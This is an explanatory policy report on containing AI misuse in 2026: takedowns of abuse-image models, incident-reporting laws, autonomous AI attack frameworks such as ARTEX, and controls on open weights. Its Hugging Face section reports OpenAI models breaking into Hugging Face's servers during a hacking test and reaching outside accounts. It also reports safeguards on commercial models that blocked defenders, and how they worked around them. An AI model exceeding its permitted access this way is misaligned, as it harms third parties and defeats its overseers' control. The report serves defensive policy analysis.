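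These measures can stop a particular offender or remove an image from a website, but the capability remains in circulation, and newer open models have added to it. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board where people request fake sexual images of real people. Over 41 days in early 2026, they found 24,105 such images and videos, more than half of them depicting people who were not celebrities. Software that estimates which model made an image attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic pictures to the Stable Diffusion family, which includes later versions than 1.5. It attributed two-thirds of the videos to Wan, a newer open-weight model. Wan's developers had filtered inappropriate material from its training data, but other people had trained the model further to produce such material.

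Hosted models can cause harm on this scale too. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, xAI could change Grok for every user at once, just as Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 in an evening.

### What removal can still achieve

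Removing a model from a popular site deters casual users. It also breaks programs that automatically download the weights from its old address, until someone edits those programs to use a different address.

Sites can also enforce some rules fairly well. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of models that imitate real people, found no models on Civitai designed to make photorealistic images of children, which the site prohibited. Hugging Face's rules appeared to forbid all the models of identifiable people in the study, because none mentioned the person's consent, but many were still available. Hugging Face seemed to act mainly after complaints.

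Removal works less well when users expect it. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people and gave makers short notice before deleting the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media. Civitai had tightened its rules on other content a month earlier, and Wang and colleagues found that many models from the site appeared the next day on an archive that publishes no content rules.

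They also found 997 models that users could still get through this archive after the original site had removed them, about 12% of the harmful models the archive listed. Cui and colleagues report a higher figure for the sexual models that 4chan users shared through one archive, 63% of which the original host had deleted at least once. Both studies drew on collections of surviving models and could not count those that disappeared for good after a site deleted them, so the figures show that removal often fails but not how often it succeeds.

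Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to Hugging Face, where only 424 accounts had uploaded them. This concentration is a weakness for the archive, because Hugging Face could investigate those accounts much more easily than it could search millions of models. But most of the pages had no useful description, so users were unlikely to find and report them.

Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share the hashes of models they have removed. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and other sites could use it to reject exact copies automatically. But even a trivial change to the file produces a different hash. The Hugging Face page that preserves Stable Diffusion 1.5 also links to a smaller version that stores the model's numbers less precisely and makes much the same pictures. A site that checked only for the original's hash would not detect this version.

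Businesses that run models for customers have more reason to obey a court or a payment processor than people who run them at home. Wang and colleagues found that just two such businesses offered 3,930 of the harmful models. When such a business drops a model, people without suitable hardware or technical skill lose access to it. Removal therefore mainly reduces how many people can easily use a model. That matters more for abuse images, where every additional user may create another victim, than for an attack that one skilled person can carry out with one copy.

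### Reporting deadlines and recall powers

Lawmakers have since written AI incident rules, mostly for much larger models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act requires incident reporting for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Status in December 2026 |
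|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after the developer discovers it; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that it occurred | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice, depending on the harm | Duty since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

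Neither LLaMA nor Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have come near these thresholds. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, or about one-eighteenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 took even less. Thiel warned in 2023 that the computing used to train a model is a poor guide to the harm it can do, and his own example would not trigger the reporting duties in any of the three laws.

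If a model above the thresholds leaked as LLaMA did, the developer might have nothing to report to California until somebody was hurt or killed, because SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU's Code of Practice suits this case better because developers who sign it promise to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Copies could spread over BitTorrent before then, but the report could still give hosting sites an early warning.

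The harm from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits the American laws even less well. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Thousands of separate offences against individual children do not count as such an incident. The EU's code could apply if the model were large enough, because the code covers serious harm to a person's mental health, with a 15-day reporting deadline.

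Of the three laws, only the EU's provides for a recall. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is effective for a hosted model, because the provider can comply by switching the model off.

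For published weights, the power would have roughly the same effect as Runway's removal. The Act's definition of a recall, which was written for AI systems rather than models, covers any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return or the end of its use. A provider might therefore satisfy the law with a sincere attempt that fails.

The power would also mostly not apply to people who make derivatives. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original, and a LoRA uses a tiny fraction of that. The Commission could order the original developer to withdraw its model while hundreds of altered versions remained online, each from someone without these duties. Other laws, such as Britain's ban on tools adapted for child abuse, can apply to some of those people.

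### What a developer can report without seeing use

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, and the developer of an open model has no logs of how other people use it. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that duties to monitor a model after release therefore do little to reduce the risk. A developer that never learns of an incident never misses a 72-hour deadline. The final version of the EU's code partly reflects this difficulty. Özcan and colleagues explain that it directs developers of open models towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

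The developer of an open-weight model can still report useful information, including when and where it published the weights, the hash of each file, how many downloads its own page recorded and what its tests found before release. It can also report faults that outsiders discover in the model. For example, Runway could have told hosting sites about Thiel's findings in December 2023 and listed the derivatives it knew of, even without knowing how anyone had used the model.

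After an incident, the developer can help if somebody else supplies the evidence. If the police seize a laptop containing an altered image model, the developer cannot tell them who else has the model, but it can compare the file with the original, identify which safeguards the owner removed and test whether other versions have the same weakness. It can then send hosting sites the hash of the altered file.

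Reporting systems for open models therefore have to accept information from victims, police and hosting sites as well as developers. SB 53 partly meets this need by requiring California's Office of Emergency Services to accept public reports of critical safety incidents. Victims may not know which model was involved, so a useful form would let them describe the harm and attach the evidence without naming the model.

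## The 2026 intrusions: responding when the attacker's model cannot be switched off

The victim of an AI-driven attack usually has no control over the attacker's model and may not know which model it is. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, when an AI system broke into its servers. Its staff stopped the intrusion before they found out where it had come from.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

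Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, a system of AI models that carries out a long series of actions without a person directing each one. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* dates the intrusion to the weekend of 11 July. The system got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers. It reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used.

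Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and it verified that its own published software was clean. A tampered model on such a popular site could have reached many other organisations. On 16 July the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to a break-in. Staff then closed the flaw, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They began replacing other credentials as a precaution, brought in outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. They also changed the alert system so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed the response.

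On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but by the time it contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun reconstructing it. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

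The attacker's model could therefore be switched off in this case, though Hugging Face did not know this. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that had taken part, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. It also reviewed its models' activity elsewhere, found that they had accessed four accounts on other services during the incident, and said it was notifying the services' owners.

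But these measures came after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. Its staff needed to know which machines and credentials the intruder had reached, which they could learn from their own systems. Knowing which model was used mattered later, for establishing who was responsible and preventing a repeat.

### Why commercial models refused to help

The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face used AI agents to read it, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours, when such work would usually take days.

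Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. They could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, since either might paste in the same command and ask what it does. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company.

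Safety testers had found that GLM-5.2 did not refuse hacking tasks that stated no malicious purpose. This makes the model useful to attackers, but it also helped Hugging Face. The company advised other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one. It did not present its experience as an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in recommending them. However, OpenAI's account confirms that Hugging Face was using open models for the investigation. It is less clear how many other victims could do the same. Hugging Face has AI specialists and suitable hardware, while a small hospital may have neither. Readers who commented on the disclosure disagreed about how much equipment a smaller organisation would need.

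Developers of hosted models can reduce the problem by checking defenders' identities in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for this after the intrusion. An organisation that applies only once it is under attack may lose hours to the process. Even approved organisations still send their logs to an outside company and depend on continued access, which users of Mythos 5 lost overnight in June.

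### Automated attack software since September

In September 2026, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) noted that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

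Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed them to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct a language model through the stages of an attack. Security professionals originally designed this software to test systems with the owners' permission.

The NCSC said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API reseller sells access to a hosted model. The model's developer can close the reseller's account but may never learn who was sending the requests.

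The weaknesses attackers were exploiting were not new, and the NCSC thought the tools the AI agents used gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the agents did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. They search exhaustively and adjust at once when an attempt fails, so an attacker may need only minutes to find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later activity.

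The NCSC's main reassurance was that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly every attack it had seen. That judgement applies to the attacks of autumn 2026 and may not hold once open models match the closed ones that broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network.

The program that worried officials most was ARTEX, which a developer published on GitHub in July, saying it was for authorised testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, reports that criminals were using it by August. ARTEX does not contain a model. The user can connect it to a hosted model from Anthropic or OpenAI, or to one from a family with published weights, such as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi.

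Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' ARTEX installations that researchers analysed, and DeepSeek's Flash models accounted for most of the use. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards against such work. This is the best available evidence of which models the attackers preferred, but it covers only installations that researchers could examine, and more careful attackers may have chosen other models. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so these attacks did not necessarily run on the attackers' own computers.

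The popularity of cheap models also suggests that the capability lag matters less for some attacks. In AISI's network tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro got less far than Anthropic's Opus models, but at a small fraction of the cost. An attacker looking for known weaknesses in thousands of organisations may care more about price than the extra skill. Delaying the release of the strongest open models would do little to stop such attacks.

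ARTEX was no easier to withdraw than a model. Its developer denied responsibility for crimes that other people committed with it and removed it from GitHub in October (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). By then other people had copies and altered versions, and there was a commercial edition. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count does not measure the number of attackers.

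### Confirmed and suspected uses of AI

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it publicly four weeks later. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said "this was done with AI tools" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*, 2026), but did not name them. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for the EU's institutions, had identified ARTEX. Even if that is right, the model could have been open or closed, because ARTEX works with both.

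The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution and had restored most of them by 19 November, according to Cameron (2026), in *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*. Payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation were reportedly disrupted for more than ten days. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff in general and knew of no ransom demand. The investigation was still open.

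In the United States, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) confirms that attackers had used such software in "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA, the federal agency that helps protect these organisations' networks, would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

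The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a warning of 5 December, describes campaigns around the world since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. (The FBI and CISA both now use "super intelligence" as a term for AI.) According to ThreatRoundup, the FBI named no victims in the warning and gave no count of incidents.

The FBI's November alert linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which criminals took personal information about some 67,000 people. It also described an attack on users of a ConnectWise backup service that gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. Six days later, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced a version that mentioned only "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. The two versions differ on whether the attackers got into the accounts, which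 shows how uncertain early damage figures can be.

In Japan, the rise in reported breaches is well documented, but the role of AI is not. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives the number of reports it received about unauthorised access to personal data (the daily averages are calculated from its figures):

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
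|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The first 16 days of October brought about two-thirds as many reports as the 1,256 made in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Some of the increase may come from double counting, because a company and the contractor that handles its data can both report the same incident. But the figures leave out banks and telephone companies, which report to other authorities.

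The commission did not count AI-assisted attacks separately. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com article, describes many of the attacks as AI-powered, while News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* refers more cautiously to concerns about the "possible use" of Chinese-developed AI. The timing fits the spread of ARTEX, but that is weak evidence about any particular breach.

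Some suspicions had even less evidence to support them. In mid-November, Microsoft 365, American banks and the US air traffic authority all suffered disruptions within days of the FBI's first alert. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found that officials had not linked any of these disruptions to ARTEX and that technical faults explained several of them.

### The race to repair PHP

In October, website operators had to patch two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, while attackers were already trying to exploit them. The flaws could let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. Security researchers found them after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

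PHP's developers released patches on 21 October. By then, someone had published a working exploit online. Security agencies told operators to install the patches immediately or take their systems offline, according to *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies also saw early attempts.

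Ordinary operators therefore had no time to prepare. Many spent the first day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed correctly. A company with an up-to-date list of its software could skip the first task.

Two days after the repairs, another serious flaw became public, and its fix was not due until November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed seven critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). One of these fixes completed an October repair that had not fully worked, so even operators who had followed every instruction in October had been exposed for about four weeks.

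The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation reduced the danger by temporarily limiting access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Defenders seem to have avoided the worst outcome that month, whether because they repaired enough servers in time or because attackers were slower than people feared.

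It is unclear how many of the attackers used AI. Attackers may not need a capable model once a working exploit is online, so switching one off would have given website operators little protection.

### Containing the attack

Isolating systems and revoking credentials work the same way whether the attacker uses DeepSeek, Claude or no AI at all. The attacker cannot reach a server that the victim has disconnected or log in with a cancelled password.

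The attackers' speed is the main difficulty. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting an organisation to obtaining privileged access in under three hours. A company that leaves Saturday's warnings until Monday would respond too late. News On Japan reports that security experts in Japan also blamed slow decisions for letting damage spread.

The FBI therefore recommends automatically isolating affected systems and revoking compromised credentials, with staff reviewing these actions afterwards. It also recommends replacing software's permanent credentials with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task. A credential that expires after an hour gives a thief less time to use it and leaves the victim with fewer to revoke.

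The FBI is asking for a few simple actions that do not require an AI system to run the whole defence, so its advice need not conflict with Chismon's view that autonomous AI defences are too immature to rely on. The FBI also wants people to approve payments and changes to records when an organisation's own AI tools have been reading outside material. Constantin (2026) notes part of this last recommendation in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*.

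Automatic isolation can itself do damage. If a false alarm disconnects an office laptop, its owner loses an hour's work, but disconnecting a hospital's patient records could do more harm than many attacks. An organisation can isolate laptops automatically and require someone on call to approve the disconnection of critical systems, though that person then has to keep up with every alarm about those systems.

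A large number of attacks can also overwhelm the people who clean up afterwards. If a firm that helps hacked companies can take on 10 new cases a week but 20 arrive each week, 40 companies will be waiting after four weeks. AI analysis like Hugging Face's could let the firm take more cases, but somebody still has to rebuild machines and decide when a system is safe to reconnect.

### Repairing software and sharing warnings

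Fixing flaws does not depend on the attacker's model either, but it is probably the step most easily overwhelmed by the number of flaws, because AI helps both attackers and defenders find them faster than many organisations can install fixes. The FBI advises organisations to start with flaws that lead directly to critical systems rather than follow a general severity ranking. CISA suggests taking a system off the internet if its owner cannot fix it promptly.

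Blocking the attacker's servers is less durable. The FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to recent attacks but told organisations to check them before blocking any. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used in November may belong to an innocent business in December. Blocking the whole list without checking might cut off an organisation's own customers.

Companies that supply the model or the hardware can interrupt an attack too, and here the attacker's choice of model does matter:

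- If the attacker has an account for a closed hosted model, its developer can close the account.
- If the attacker buys access from a reseller, the developer can cut off the reseller, but the attacker may find another.
- If the attacker runs open weights on a rented server, the rental company can shut down the server, but the attacker can take the weights elsewhere.
- If the attacker runs open weights on private hardware, no supplier can intervene.

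Victims can help one another by sharing indicators, which are traces of an attack such as server addresses and file names. This works with either kind of model, and it is more useful because many attackers use ARTEX and leave similar traces. CISA wrote its alert with Canada's cyber agency, and Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar ones (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*). The FBI's six-step Countershift programme aims to get reports to responders faster (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

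Victims do not always want to publish what they know. Regnier defended the Commission's four-week silence by saying publicising its defences could make them less effective. That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but a victim can still warn other institutions privately, and the Commission said it was in contact with CERT-EU. AI incident laws do not settle what victims must share, because their reporting deadlines mostly apply to model developers.

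Indicators also go out of date as attackers change their tools, and a long list takes time to check. CISA therefore also recommends watching for general signs of an automated attack, such as sudden bursts of activity, according to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026). Current attack programs are noisy enough for this to work well, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be quieter.

### Finding the operators

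People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup, so the police usually have someone to look for. Hugging Face reported its intrusion before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI identified the source because it could examine its own models' activity. Investigators would not have had that help if the intruder had been running an open-weight model privately.

ARTEX also makes the police's work harder because people with little technical skill can use it to attack several organisations at once. The police can easily get more cases than they can handle, since an investigation can take months and an intrusion may take only hours. Government-backed groups use ARTEX too, and their governments are unlikely to extradite their members.

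An arrest can help more than one victim. Researchers have learned which models attackers used by examining their ARTEX installations. Police who seize a machine running ARTEX may also find evidence of intrusions that other organisations have not yet noticed, and can warn them to isolate their systems and change their credentials.

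## The 2026 dispute over controls on open weights

In the second half of 2026, officials in both the United States and China considered restricting open-weight models. The American debate revived in July, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group, cites evaluations on which only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Kimi K3. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026).

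The simplest proposal was to ban developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models, or to require them to get a licence first. Such a law would bind American developers but not Moonshot or Z.ai, and it would face the free-speech objections that Bernstein and Junger raised against the encryption rules.

Technology companies opposed a ban in a joint letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They pointed out that open-source software, which began as a challenge to companies that kept their code secret, now supports most of the internet and some US military systems. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* lists Nvidia, Meta, Dell, IBM and Hugging Face among the signatories and says OpenAI signed a few days later. Many of these companies have a stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models,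 and Hugging Face distributes the model files. OpenAI's support is more notable because it mainly sells access to hosted models.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would leave other countries to lead in them. Other countries largely led already. In a ranking that two House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A ban on American releases would therefore have done little to limit what attackers could use in 2026. It would achieve more if an American company planned to publish a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra.

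### The exemption from pre-release review

In June, President Trump signed an order that let the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. Officials described the testing framework to AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. American open-weight models were exempt. The review was voluntary even for closed models, but executives thought skipping it would be risky.

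If the purpose is containment, the exemption covers the wrong kind of model, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one.

The best defence of the exemption is that releasing American open models added little danger because they were weaker than Chinese ones people could already download. This fails once an American open model takes the lead. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. The government would have to notice the improvement before the developer published the weights.

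*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right asked for its release and that officials had shown it to few open-source developers. In a lawsuit over the records, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework. An open-model developer who wanted to run the same tests voluntarily could not find out what they were.

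### Limits on buying Chinese models

American officials made more progress with restrictions on buying Chinese models. In October, the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order exempts national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions. China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

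Members of Congress proposed wider limits. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two of them:

- The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill of 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese organisations, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also cover models that other people substantially derived from them through fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

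On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They found that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. They studied three American companies as examples and, in the part of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. Airbnb used versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handled about 80,000 customer conversations a day. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere had built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

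The committees made 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including support for American open models, a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that would record which models a product contains. That record would also help with incident response, because if researchers found a fault in a Moonshot model, Cursor's customers would know that it might affect them.

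The chairmen compared Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, and a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if its maker withdraws. But replacing a model can be slow. DoorDash said it could switch most uses almost immediately but might need up to six months for a model embedded in a larger system. The committees also cited research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

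Restrictions on which models agencies can buy can protect them from faults in those models, but they don't stop attackers from using the same models. They could also hinder investigators. Many of the attackers using ARTEX had connected it to DeepSeek's models, so an agency that wanted to reproduce one of these attacks might first have to request an exception.

Some American legislators preferred competition. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models because they lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

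### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government can intervene with the developers of the strongest open models before they release them. In July, its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the options went as far as barring public release (CNAS, 2026). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw a three-level policy emerging. Developers could release basic models freely, the government would review advanced ones, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

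On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and invited comments until 15 November. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would also prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open models.

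The draft has its own published exclusion for technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it would not affect copies of GLM-5.3. It also excludes foreign use through APIs, websites and apps. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, which suggests developers would need permission to publish some models.

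If Chinese developers kept their best models on their own servers, they could monitor foreign users and close attackers' accounts. Foreign victims would then depend on Chinese companies to act. In September, the United States and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might help. But the draft would not restrict how the Chinese government used the models, and developers elsewhere could still publish their own.

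The companies had also begun to limit their own releases. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, and the House chairmen noted that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### Khawam's argument and its critics

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights. It argues that export controls can still reduce the danger, "but only at the right chokepoints".

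Some critics of export controls are more interested in which country leads in AI. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* states its conclusion in its title. Another Just Security article, *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that controls can buy time but cannot decide who leads. Neither was a reply to Khawam, and both could be right without defeating his argument, because defenders need the time that controls could buy.

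In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, the International Center for Law & Economics warns against overrating chip restrictions and recommends giving more attention to cloud services, APIs, identity checks and monitoring.

### Chips

Advanced chips are a chokepoint for both training models and running large ones. American controls on selling them to China have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, according to AsiaOne, though Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls.

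The hardware needed to run a model depends first on how much memory its weights fill. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes half a byte, which is a common compressed format, the calculation is:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9

An operator would therefore need at least ten chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, the capacity of Nvidia's H200. Processing text also takes memory. Because such chips usually come in servers of eight, a practical set-up would be two servers, with 16 chips in total. At $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $400,000.

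Other models need far less at the same half a byte per weight:

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Minimum hardware, before working space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Ten 141 GB chips |
| Beam, from the American company Reflection AI | 501 billion | 251 GB | Two 141 GB chips |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 GB | One 141 GB chip |
| A small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |

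Chip controls can therefore make Kimi K3 harder to run, but they can do almost nothing to stop people from running the laptop model. Even a large model can run from ordinary computer memory if its user accepts much slower answers.

An attacker outside China can also rent the chips. Renting 16 chips for 48 hours would cost about $2,300 at an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour. Chip controls do more to delay the next Chinese model than to stop someone from running the current one.

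Besides reducing American chipmakers' sales, American chip controls may have encouraged the open releases that now worry American officials. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing supports open weights partly because China is short of computing power, and because domestic chipmakers can adapt their products to a published model. A company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can still give them the weights and let them run the model themselves.

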